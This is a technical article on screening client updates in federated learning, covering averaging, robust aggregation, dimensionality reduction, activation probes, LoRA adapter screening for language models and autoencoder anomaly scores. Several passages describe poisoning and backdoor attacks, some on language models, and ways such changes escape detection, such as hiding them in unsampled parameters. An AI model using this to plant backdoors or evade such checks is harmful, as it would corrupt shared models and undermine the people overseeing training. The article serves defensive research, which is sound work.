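# Anomaly detection on model parameters and client updates in federated learning

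## Federated learning and the updates a server must screen

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate holders keep to themselves. For example, a software company can train a phone keyboard to predict the next word without collecting what people type, and hospitals can train a shared tissue classifier without pooling their patients' slides. A central server sends out a model, each participant (a *client*) trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check directly whether a client trained properly, or trained at all, and one bad update can spoil the model for everybody. The server can examine only the update, which is a long list of numbers. Anomaly detection on client updates tries to identify from these numbers which clients sent bad updates.

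### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the procedure that most later work takes as its starting point, federated averaging. Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, runs gradient descent on them, usually for several passes, and returns its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data weigh more:

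$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples that the participating clients hold together. Since the weights add up to one, the same step reads $w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$, with $\Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$ for the distance and direction that client $k$ moved.

Take a toy model with two parameters, currently $w_t=(1.0,\ 2.0)$, and three clients.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Returned parameters | Difference from $w_t$ |
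|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | (1.2, 1.9) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| B | 300 | 0.6 | (1.1, 2.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | (1.3, 2.0) | (0.3, 0.0) |

The first parameter becomes 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1.16, and the second becomes 2.04 in the same way. Suppose a fault at C reverses its difference and multiplies it by ten, so that C returns (−2.0, 2.0). The first parameter then becomes 0.50. Although C holds only a fifth of the data, the fault has moved this parameter about three times as far as training without the fault would have, and in the opposite direction.

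Changing the weights does not fix this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client with a nonzero weight can steer any weighted sum of the updates to any value. "Byzantine" describes participants that may behave arbitrarily. The server can set a malicious client's weight to zero only if it already knows which client is malicious. The weights are also a vulnerability, because the server accepts each $n_k$ without verifying it. Nakamura (2026) uses an unweighted average for this reason in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*.

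Real updates contain far more than two numbers. The smaller of the two digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 199,210 parameters, so each update is a point in a space of 199,210 dimensions. The server may have only a few dozen such points to compare in a round.

### Parameters, gradients and differences

The literature uses "update" for three things. The *parameters* $w_{t+1}^k$ are the client's whole model after training. The *gradient* $g_k$ gives the direction in which the client's error rises fastest at the global model, before any training. The *parameter difference* $\Delta_k$, the usual meaning of "update", is the client's trained model minus the global model. After one step of gradient descent on all the client's data, with step size $\eta$, the difference equals $-\eta g_k$, and McMahan and colleagues derive federated averaging from that equivalence. The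 equivalence fails after several steps, because the difference then combines gradients from successive points along the client's own training path.

The choice matters for a detector because subtracting the same $w_t$ from every client's parameters changes the angles between clients but not the distances. The parameter vectors of clients A and B in the table have a cosine similarity of 0.997 (1 means the same direction), because both consist mostly of the shared starting model. After subtracting $w_t$, their cosine similarity is 0.32.

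It also changes what a given attack looks like. Sign-flipping is a standard test case. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, implement it by flipping the sign of the model weights, and *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) defines it the same way. Client A's parameters would then become (−1.2, −1.9), a distance of 4.5 from its honest parameters. Reversing only A's difference gives (0.8, 2.1), a distance of 0.45. Both attacks are called sign-flipping, but showing that a detector catches the first does not show that it catches the second.

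### Where abnormal updates come from

Much of what goes wrong is accidental. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels. Cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low voltage can also flip bits in memory, and as *PHOENIX* (2026) notes, some of these flips raise no error but still alter the parameters that training produces. A flip in the exponent of a stored number can make one coordinate extremely large and leave the rest unchanged, while a flip in its last digits is too small to distinguish from ordinary noise.

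*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) says that bugs in data preparation are harder to find in federated learning than in a data centre because engineers cannot look at the data. *Beyond Parameter Space* simulates the extreme case, a client that never trains properly, with one that returns randomly initialised weights unrelated to any other client's. A client that trains correctly on bad data is a subtler problem. In *ASMR* (2025), Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay had some clients train on tissue images overlaid with blood cells or grease spots, choosing artefacts severe enough to cut the global model's performance by 50 to 60%. They detect malfunctioning clients by the direction of their update vectors, which lie at larger angles to those of honest clients than the honest clients' vectors do to one another.

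Free-riders send a fabricated update without training, in order to collect the model or a reward. In *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, Lin, Du and Liu (2019) placed one free-rider among 100 clients learning to classify handwritten digits and had it send random numbers between −0.0001 and 0.0001. The entries of this fake update varied much less than those of the honest ones. Lin and colleagues then applied an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. Autoencoders normally rebuild unusual inputs badly, but this one rebuilt the free-rider's update with the lowest error of all 100 clients. Other free-riders resend the change between earlier global models, which is close to the previous round's average update, scaled by the server's learning rate. If such an update looks suspicious at all, it is because it is too typical or because two free-riders using the same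 method send identical copies. Nakamura adds the *dynamic* free-rider, such as a company whose budget shrinks, which trains honestly for some rounds and then stops. In a detector that pools evidence over rounds, its earlier honest updates will still count in its favor.

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's overall accuracy or to keep training from converging. An attacker can corrupt the training data or tamper with the update directly. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls these data poisoning and model poisoning. Crude attacks, such as sending a reversed or random vector, produce updates that lie far from the honest ones and are easy to discard. Later attacks, surveyed in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024), keep the manipulation within the scale of the spread among honest updates.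 Yin and colleagues had already warned that Byzantine clients sending only moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. Training on wrong labels falls between these two kinds of attack. The update comes from real training and may have an ordinary length, but the server can look for a trace in the part of the last layer that serves the mislabelled classes.

A backdoor attack leaves the fewest signs for the server to detect, because the model misbehaves only on inputs the attacker chooses and its accuracy on ordinary test data need not drop. The same 2024 survey describes an attack that trains the model on the ordinary and hidden tasks together and changes only a small fraction of the parameters. Any anomaly score that sums over the whole update vector will dilute such a change.

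### The vocabulary of detection

A detector assigns each update an *anomaly score*, which is higher when the update looks less like normal ones, and flags the update when the score passes a *threshold*. *Unsupervised* detection fits the detector to a mixed, unlabelled collection and assumes that few examples are abnormal. *Semi-supervised* detection in this field usually means fitting the detector only to examples believed to be normal. *Contamination* is the share of abnormal examples in the data used for fitting. Lin and colleagues fitted their detectors to the updates under test, including the free-rider's, which is unsupervised detection at 1% contamination. Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder beforehand on updates the server had accumulated, which is semi-supervised only if those updates were normal.

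To see how a detector's success is measured, suppose that 10 of 100 clients are abnormal and the detector flags 12 clients, 8 of them correctly. *Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 8/12, or 67%. *Recall*, the share of abnormal clients caught (some papers call it the true positive rate), is 8/10, or 80%. *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73. The *false positive rate*, the share of honest clients flagged, is 4/90, or 4.4%.

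Precision depends strongly on how common abnormal clients are. If only one client in 100 is abnormal, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate will flag between four and five honest clients and at most one abnormal one, so precision falls to about 15%. An F1 score measured with 30% abnormal clients is therefore a poor guide to performance in a deployment where faults are rare.

All four figures also depend on the threshold, whereas the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal update scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) reports the AUC and a false positive rate averaged over many thresholds. One of its tests includes both a free-rider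 and an honest client that holds rare classes. This case matters most in practice because client data are typically *non-IID*, meaning that they come from different distributions, so honest updates also differ from one another.

### Screening and robust aggregation

To screen updates, the server scores each one and excludes or down-weights the abnormal ones before averaging. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of bad updates, whoever sent them. Four such rules appear throughout the literature.

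Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which scores each of the $n$ updates in a round by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of bad clients the server allows for. The server then adopts the single update with the lowest score. Krum's robustness guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so tolerating one bad client requires at least five clients in total.

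The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and keeps the middle value across clients. It needs an honest majority but no estimate of how many clients are bad.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but it removes a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest. That fraction must be large enough to cover the bad clients, so the server must know how many there are, as *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out.

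The geometric median is the point $z$ that minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k\lVert z-w_k\rVert$, the sum of unsquared distances to the clients' vectors $w_k$ with weights $\alpha_k$. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) give a bound that holds whatever the corrupted clients send, provided those clients carry less than half the total weight. They compute the median approximately through secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only sums. Their method roughly triples the communication.

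In practice people often prefer MultiKrum, which keeps several of the best-scoring updates, to Krum, which keeps only one. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

In the three-client example with C at fault, the median of the first parameter's changes (0.2, 0.1 and −3.0) is 0.1, so the parameter moves to 1.1 instead of falling to 0.50. The server doesn't need to identify C as the faulty client. But suppose five honest clients take part and only one has pictures of a rare class. A parameter that matters for that class changes by 0.5 at this client and by zero at the other four. The average changes the parameter by 0.1, but the median leaves it unchanged, so the model learns nothing about the class from that parameter. Krum discards even more, because it keeps only one client's update.

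Robust aggregation does not remove all the harm either. Yin and colleagues show that for a well-behaved class of problems, with $m$ clients, a fraction $\alpha$ of them bad, and $s$ IID examples per client, no method can bring the error below the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{s}+1/\sqrt{sm}$. The second term is the ordinary error from finite data. With 100 clients, the two terms are equal at $\alpha=0.1$, so ten bad clients can add about as much error as the limited data do, ignoring constants.

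Li and colleagues compared anomaly detection with robust aggregation directly. In each round, 20 clients took part, each holding one writer's handwritten characters, and 30% of them were attackers. Excluding every update with an above-average anomaly score gave almost the accuracy of federated averaging without attackers. Under sign-flipping, it beat the geometric median, the best of the robust rules they tried, by 10% or more. That is a real advantage on non-IID data, but the attack reversed whole parameter vectors, which makes it among the easiest to detect. Their remark that the geometric median cannot withstand very large values looks mistaken. They cite the Krum paper, but the argument worked out there concerns a different rule, which minimises *squared* distances, and the bound Pillutla and colleagues proved for the geometric median covers values of any size.

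Konstantin and colleagues report more mixed results. When they set MultiKrum to the correct number of bad clients, three in ten, it beat their own screen by 2.8% in average accuracy on a mixture of attacks and faulty data. They then varied the number by having four clients each misbehave in 75% of rounds. MultiKrum kept excluding three clients per round, and only their screen, which recalculates its cut-off each time, still performed well. Both tests used homogeneous data, where honest clients resemble one another and screening is easiest.

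Screening identifies which clients are abnormal. Li and colleagues point out that an operator with this information can report an abnormal client, withhold the model from it and refuse it payment. A hospital with a dirty scanner would presumably also want to know. But a screening error penalizes a particular honest client, perhaps in every round. Robust aggregation doesn't require the server to judge any client abnormal, but it can discard honest information without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues also tried one intermediate approach, dividing each client's weight by the square of its anomaly score, so that a client with a score of 3 keeps a ninth of its weight before the server rescales the weights to sum to one.

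Building a screen takes a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the rest. The builder must first establish whether the server can read individual updates at all, then choose whether to score parameters or differences, and whether to use the whole vector or a shorter summary of it. The next step is to pick a scoring method and find updates clean enough to fit it on. The builder then sets a threshold, which determines how many honest clients the system will wrongly flag, and decides whether a flag means exclusion, a lower weight or contacting the client. Honest clients with unusual data need some protection from that threshold. The model keeps changing as it trains, so the builder also needs a rule for refitting the detector. Another requirement is an estimate of how much damage an update could do while still scoring as normal. Finally, the builder tests the screen against faults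 and attacks that were not used in any of the earlier choices.

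## Turning a client's update into a vector that can be scored

A round with 100 clients gives the server only 100 examples to learn from, and for McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network, each example is 199,210 numbers long. Most screening methods therefore replace each update with a much shorter *surrogate vector* and score that. Shortening an update always discards information, and no scoring method can find a fault that lies entirely in the discarded part.

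### Why the raw update is a poor input

A textbook anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector $x$ lies from the mean $\bar x$ relative to the usual spread in that direction:

$$D^2(x)=(x-\bar x)^\top S^{-1}(x-\bar x),\qquad S=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top .$$

The covariance matrix $S$ records how each pair of coordinates varies together across the $n$ updates. Each term in its sum has rank one, so it describes variation along a single direction. The $n$ deviations from the mean sum to zero, so any one can be computed from the others, and the rank of $S$ is at most $n-1$. With 100 updates, $S$ describes variation along at most 99 directions and records zero variance along the other 199,111, so it has no inverse and the formula cannot be used.

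The usual fix is to measure distance only within those 99 directions, but then every update used in the fit gets the same score. When the deviations span $n-1$ dimensions, $D^2$ equals $(n-1)^2/n$ for each of these updates. In the earlier three-client example, all three clients score 1.33 whether C is honest or reverses its difference and multiplies it by ten. An update that was not used in the fit lies mostly along directions with zero recorded variance, so even an honest one looks extremely anomalous.

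The same shortage of examples affects neural detectors. The autoencoder that Li and colleagues used starts with a layer of 64 units. That layer needs 192,000 weights for the 3,000 coordinates they used, and would need 12.7 million for all 199,210. They justify the surrogate on the grounds that it reduces computation, but the lack of data seems to be at least as good a reason.

### Which parameters to keep

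Subtracting the global model from each client's parameters leaves distances between clients within a round unchanged and removes the global model's movement from comparisons across rounds. It also exposes a free-rider that returns the global model untouched, since its difference from that model is exactly zero even though its parameters look ordinary. The subtraction discards only the global model's position, which the server already has.

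The choice of layer is riskier. Li and colleagues drew their 3,000 weights at random from the 9,216 in the last convolutional layer, or about a third of them. But that layer holds about 1% or less of the network's parameters, since most are in the fully connected layers that follow. A client could change those later layers completely without altering its surrogate. Their tests could not reveal this weakness because all three attacks they tested change every layer.

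Sampling uniformly from the whole network creates a different imbalance. In the 199,210-parameter network, the first layer holds 157,000 parameters and the last only 2,010. A sample of 3,000 would include about 2,360 from the first layer and 30 from the last, or three per digit. Yet training on wrong labels shows up in the last layer. Taking a fixed number of coordinates from each layer is probably a better default when nobody knows where a fault will appear.

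### Sampling and random projection

Suppose a client alters 100 of 200,000 coordinates and the server scores a random sample of 3,000. Each altered coordinate has a 1.5% chance of being sampled, so the sample contains 1.5 of them on average. The chance that it contains none is about $(1-0.015)^{100}$, or 22%. In that case the surrogate is identical to an honest client's.

If the client repeats the change and the server draws a new sample each round, the chance of missing it every time falls to 5% after two rounds and 1% after three. However, a learned detector needs a fixed sample, because a detector fitted to one set of coordinates cannot score another. A fixed sample that misses the change once will miss it every time. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) also object in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* that attackers can hide changes in the coordinates a server does not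 sample.

Some detectors use random projection to shorten a client's update before scoring it. The server multiplies the update $x$, which has $p$ coordinates, by a random matrix $P$ with $k$ rows. Each of the $k$ results is a random weighted sum of all $p$ coordinates. If the entries of $P$ are independent with mean zero and variance $1/k$, the squared length of $Px$ equals that of $x$ on average, with a typical relative error of about $\sqrt{2/k}$.

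Projection dilutes a sparse change, though. Assume for simplicity that honest coordinates vary independently around zero with equal spread, and that the client shifts each of its 100 coordinates by ten times that spread. The table compares the resulting shifts with the normal variation among honest updates.

| Vector scored | Rise in squared length (standard deviations) | Typical shift in an affected entry (standard deviations) |
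|---|---|---|
| All 200,000 coordinates | 16 | 10 |
| 3,000 sampled coordinates | 1.9 on average, none in 22% of samples | 10, if the sample contains one |
| 3,000 random projections | about 1.9 | about 0.2 |

The figure of 16 is too optimistic, because the change raises the squared length by only 5%, and honest clients in a real system differ in length by much more than that. It is more realistic to look for individual coordinates with extreme values. Sampling allows this in 78% of draws, but projection spreads the change so thinly that no entry stands out. Zuo and colleagues exclude the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean from their method because projection destroys the information those rules need.

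For rules based on distances, projection works well. Zuo and colleagues prove that, with $M$ clients, every squared length in the space spanned by the updates changes by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided

$$k\ge\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\left(M+2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of model parameters does not appear in the formula. In their experiments, with 50 clients and $k=4{,}096$, the formula gives $\epsilon\approx0.5$ for $\delta=0.05$, which allows the error caused by bad clients to triple. This guarantee is loose partly because it covers every weighted combination of the updates. The squared distance between two particular clients typically changes by only about 2%. If only pairwise distances matter, the older Johnson-Lindenstrauss result, which *LiBRA* (2026) applies to client selection, requires $k$ to grow only with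 the logarithm of the number of clients.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, projection cut the server's time for Krum from about 8 seconds to 0.07, usually with similar or better accuracy. Projection worked less well with Bulyan, another distance-based rule. With 30% bad clients on the larger TinyImageNet set, it reduced Bulyan's accuracy by between 5 and 7 percentage points under three attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as marginal. Under a fourth attack on the same data, Krum failed to converge with or without projection, which is unsurprising because projection preserves distances and therefore the weaknesses of rules that rely on them.

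### Principal components and summary statistics

Principal component analysis (PCA) computes its directions from the data. The first component is the direction along which the updates vary most, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. By the rank argument above, 20 updates have at most 19 components.

*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) keeps five principal components for 20 clients and then clusters the results. It also tests each client's update on digit images that the server holds. In experiments with three rounds of training on handwritten digits, where up to 48% of clients mislabelled one class, the full system detected 75% of malicious clients. Removing PCA cut detection to 66.75%, while removing the server's test cut it much further, to 38.25%.

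These conditions also favoured PCA. When honest clients have similar data and nearly half of all clients are malicious, the difference between the two groups may well be the largest source of variation. With non-IID data, the leading components are likely to reflect which classes each honest client holds, and a small backdoor may lie almost entirely in the discarded components. Kavuri and colleagues tested only IID data and acknowledge that divergence is a less reliable sign of malice when clients' data differ widely.

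A server can reduce each update further, to a few summary statistics such as its length (norm), the standard deviation of its entries and its cosine similarity to a reference. A hundred examples are plenty for estimating how three numbers vary together. Simple statistics sometimes work better than complicated methods. For example, a low standard deviation identified the free-rider that Lin and colleagues' autoencoder missed. However, reversing an update's sign changes neither its length nor its standard deviation. It does change the sign of the cosine similarity, but that measure needs a trustworthy reference. *GradCAM-AE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing defence, FLTrust, that gets its reference by training on a clean dataset at the server. None of the three statistics helps much in detecting the sparse change above, which lengthens the update by only 2.5%.

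### Running the model on test inputs

The server can also examine what the client's model computes instead of its parameters. The server runs each returned model on a few test inputs, called probes, and records the *activations*, the outputs of the units in some layer.

*FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024) runs 100 images of handwritten digits through each client's model and records the 128 activations in the layer before the output. The network has 235,146 parameters and 50 clients took part in each round, so scoring parameters would have given the detector 50 examples of 235,146 numbers each. Using the activations for each image gives it 5,000 examples of 128 numbers. These examples are not independent, since each client supplies 100 of them, but the detector's problem is far easier. The server subtracts the geometric median of all clients' activations, then scores the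 result with an autoencoder that also receives the digit's label.

FedCAM and FedCVAE, an earlier method that scores a surrogate made of model weights, performed about equally well against added noise and sign-flipping. When 10% or 30% of clients planted a backdoor, FedCAM suppressed it from the start of training, but FedCVAE did not. The backdoor's trigger was a white square covering about an eighth of the image, and all clients had IID data, so it is unclear whether the backdoor result holds for subtler triggers or clients with more varied data.

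FedCAM can miss changes to the output layer because it records activations from the layer before it. A client that changed only the output layer's weights could alter every prediction while leaving its recorded activations unchanged.

GradCAM-AE avoids this particular gap by using the class score as well. The server picks one test image and runs it through each client's model. Let $A^m$ be the $m$-th feature map in the last convolutional layer, a grid of $H\times W$ activations, and let $Y$ be the model's score for a class. The method weights each map by its average influence on that score and adds the maps together:

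$$\alpha_m=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^m_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_m\alpha_m A^m\Big).$$

The result $L$ is a heat map of the regions that raised the score. An autoencoder then looks for clients with unusual heat maps.

Zheng and colleagues tested it with 18 honest clients and two attackers, whose updates stayed within a set distance of the honest ones. On IID CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 network, MultiKrum applied to the raw updates caught 4.5% of the malicious ones. Krum applied to the heat maps caught all of them, as did the autoencoder. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the change of representation, although the comparison somewhat favours the heat maps because the attack was designed to evade distance checks on raw updates. On non-IID data, Krum's recall on the heat maps fell to 62.5%, while the autoencoder kept 100% recall with 94%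 precision.

With the most uneven data Zheng and colleagues tried, the global model's accuracy fell to 0.6, from 0.83 at the intermediate setting. They attribute the drop to poorer detection. They did not test backdoors, although they expect the method to extend to them. The smallest change they report altered 20% of the parameters, hundreds of times the share in the sampling example. A single image also gives little information about what a model does with other classes.

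Both methods need suitable test images. *LiBRA* instead starts from artificial patterns that the server generates from a seed. It optimises these patterns under each client's model to produce a fingerprint from the model's logits, the raw class scores. This removes the need to find real images but requires an optimisation for every client.

### Deciding what to do about size

Scaling every update to length one stops long updates from dominating, but it also discards their original lengths. Client C's honest difference was (0.3, 0.0). If C had multiplied it by ten without reversing it, the honest and multiplied versions would both become (1, 0) after scaling, and the detector could not tell them apart.

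Scoring updates without normalising their length can penalise honest clients. If an autoencoder reconstructs the same proportion of two updates and one is twice as long, the longer one's squared error is four times as large. Length often depends on how much data a client has. In the handwriting data that Li and colleagues used, writers had 229 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 90. Each client made the same number of passes over its data, so a writer one standard deviation above the average took 2.3 times as many training steps as a writer one below. If length grew in proportion to the number of steps, their squared errors would differ by a factor of about five. The true factor is probably smaller, because successive steps partly cancel, but the error would still depend on how much data each writer had.

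Size can dominate the score, as it does in FedCVAE. As Bellafqira and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts the geometric median from each surrogate and feeds the result to an untrained autoencoder. Inputs near zero give errors near zero and distant ones give large errors, so the score is largely a measure of distance from the median, which the server could calculate without a neural network. This fits the criticism in *FL-CLEANER* (2025) that FedCVAE's results on non-IID data cover only attacks with exaggerated magnitudes, which are fairly easy to detect.

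SecureFed, by contrast, counts a large update in a client's favour. One term of its trust score is the update's length divided by the longest length in the round. In the three-client example, faulty client C would get the maximum score of 1 on this term, while A and B would get 0.07 and 0.05. This term therefore gives the highest score to the kind of fault that does the most damage to an average, though the other terms might correct for it.

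A reasonable compromise is to score direction and size separately, by scaling the update to length one and keeping the logarithm of its original length as an extra feature. The server can then detect extreme lengths without letting ordinary differences in dataset size dominate the score.

### Adapter updates for language models

Language models have billions of parameters, but clients that fine-tune one together usually train only a small addition to it. *ProtegoFed* (2026) calls low-rank adaptation (LoRA) the mainstream method for federated instruction tuning. In LoRA, each adapted weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and the client learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, the two factors contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in a full update.

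The difficulty is that different factors can describe the same correction. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$,

$$BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A).$$

With $r=1$, for example, doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves the model unchanged. If two clients' factors differ only in this way, a detector that compares the $B$ matrices would still place the clients far apart, and averaging the factors separately would give a correction 12.5% too large.

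Starting all clients from the same $A$ and $B$ reduces the problem. Usually $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. The first step of gradient descent then changes $B$ in proportion to $-GA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix $W$. This is a random projection of $G$ that depends on $A$, so two clients with identical data but different starting values of $A$ would send different $B$ matrices.

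A server can avoid the ambiguity by comparing the products. It does not need to write them out in full, because the inner product of two corrections is

$$\langle B_1A_1,\,B_2A_2\rangle=\operatorname{tr}\big[(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2A_1^\top)\big],$$

and both brackets are only $r\times r$ matrices. This is enough to calculate lengths, distances and cosines. A detector that needs an input vector, such as an autoencoder, still has to use the factors or a projection of the product.

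Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, screen the factors directly. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 through adapters with 3.41 million parameters. Their detector uses only the change in the $B$ matrices of the first transformer layer. If the adapters sit on the query and value matrices, as their total parameter count suggests, this change contains about 41,000 numbers. The detector is a logistic regression trained beforehand on labelled honest and malicious examples, so it recognises known kinds of attack and is not strictly an anomaly detector.

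The malicious clients trained on harmful conversations. When 30% of clients were malicious, the model's score on a pattern-matching safety test fell from about 91 to 52. MultiKrum raised it to 60, the best of the seven robust methods raised it to 62, and the three versions of the paper's own screen raised it to between 84 and 92. Adapter updates can therefore carry a strong signal of malicious training, at least when the detector was trained on similar attacks.

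The comparison somewhat favors the screen because only three of the ten clients took part in each round, too few for Krum's guarantee to cover even one bad client. Random selection would also give the attackers a majority in about 18% of rounds. Tao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their detector requires clients to start from the same random seed that produced its training examples, as the projection argument would predict. It may transfer poorly to another base model, and the precision of two of the three versions falls as training proceeds.

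Besides adapters, a server can screen other small parts of a language model. *FedLNS* (2026) builds its signature from the parameters of LayerNorm, a component that rescales activations inside the network. A typical 12-layer model has about 38,000 of these among more than 100 million parameters. The method targets clients that tamper with the words the model learns to predict. As with any choice of layer, an attack that leaves the chosen parameters looking normal could evade it.

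Poisoning remains a danger even when updates are small. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, without screening any clients. LoRA resisted backdoors better, by up to 30% on some datasets, but lost more accuracy under untargeted poisoning. That gap widened as the share of poisoned data grew.

Some poisoning is very hard to detect by screening clients, however their updates are represented. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites work in which poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data and were spread across otherwise honest clients. The backdoor succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing federated defences missed it. If every client has a small share of the poisoned examples, no client necessarily stands out from the others. *ProtegoFed* addresses this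 case by cleaning the clients' data.

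## Scoring updates by reconstruction error

Once the server has a short vector for each client, it scores how unusual that vector is. Many detectors use an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the vector as the score. This catches crude faults well, but an autoencoder can also perfectly reconstruct some vectors that lie far from anything an honest client has sent, so a low error does not prove that an update is normal.

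### How an autoencoder produces a score

An autoencoder consists of two networks in a row. The *encoder* $f$ turns the surrogate vector $x$ into a *code* $z=f(x)$, a much shorter list of numbers. The *decoder* $g$ turns the code back into a vector of the original length. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the vector and its copy:

$$e(x)=\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2 .$$

Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average of $e(x)$ over a set of updates, preferably all normal ones. The code is too short to hold every detail, so they learn to keep the patterns that many training updates share. An update with a different pattern should then be reconstructed less accurately.

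Suppose updates have two coordinates, and honest ones lie near (1, 1) and vary mostly along the diagonal. An autoencoder with a one-number code can learn to encode each update as $z=(x_1+x_2)/2$ and rebuild it as $(z,z)$. It encodes an honest update of (1.1, 0.9) as 1 and rebuilds it as (1, 1), so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It also rebuilds an abnormal update of (1.9, 0.1) as (1, 1), but the squared error is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, which is 81 times as large.

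Training does not guarantee that abnormal updates will have a high error. It lowers the error on the updates in the training collection and does nothing to raise it on others. If the collection contains abnormal updates, the network may learn to rebuild them too. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several studies in which this made the detector useless. The risk is greatest when there are few training examples. A linear autoencoder with a code of $d$ numbers can rebuild any $d+1$ training updates exactly, whether they are honest or not. Some abnormal vectors are also easy to rebuild, as Lin and colleagues found with the free-rider that had the lowest error of all.

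The squared error adds up over coordinates, so large layers dominate it. *FedNIA* (2025), which applies an autoencoder to the activations of clients' models, warns that this can make detection less accurate. In McMahan and colleagues' 199,210-parameter network, the last layer holds 1% of the parameters. If every parameter normally contributes the same error, ten times the usual error in the last layer raises a client's total score by only 9%. A server can avoid this by comparing each layer's error with that layer's usual error.

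### The first test on handwriting

Li and colleagues' 2019 detector has hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 units, so it compresses 3,000 sampled weights to 32 numbers. They tested it on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset of about 800,000 digits and letters in 62 classes from 3,500 writers. The writers in each round trained a small convolutional network for 20 passes over their own data. Besides sign-flipping, Li and colleagues tested added random noise and gradient ascent, which trains the model to make more errors.

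The anomaly score compares each client's error with the lowest error in the round:

$$A_k=\frac{1+e(x_k)}{1+\min_j e(x_j)} .$$

Because the score adds 1 to each error, it depends on the scale of the model's weights, a side effect the paper does not discuss. If the best client's error is 0.01 and an abnormal client's is 0.10, their scores are 1 and 1.09, which are almost the same. If all the weights and their copies were ten times larger, the errors would be 1 and 10 and the scores would be 1 and 5.5. The scale doesn't change the ranking of clients, but it matters for any rule that uses the score to set a client's weight in the average.

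Li and colleagues report a gain of 10% or more over the geometric median and show it in a plot, but they do not say whether they mean percentage points or a relative gain. If the geometric median reached 70%, for example, a gain of ten points would give 80%, while a relative gain of 10% would give 77%. The difference does not affect the argument, but it is safer not to quote the result as ten points.

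A larger problem is that Li and colleagues report only the global model's accuracy, and not the detector's precision, recall or false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many honest writers the detector excluded. The model can reach good average accuracy even if the detector regularly excludes a few honest clients.

### What a variational autoencoder changes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the fixed code with a probability distribution. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The network then draws $z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise, and the decoder rebuilds the update from the draw. Training minimises

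$$\mathcal L(x)=\mathbb E\,\lVert x-g(z)\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error averaged over the random draws. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal distribution, multiplied by a weight $\beta$ that is 1 in the basic version. The divergence is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1, and the code then carries no information about the update.

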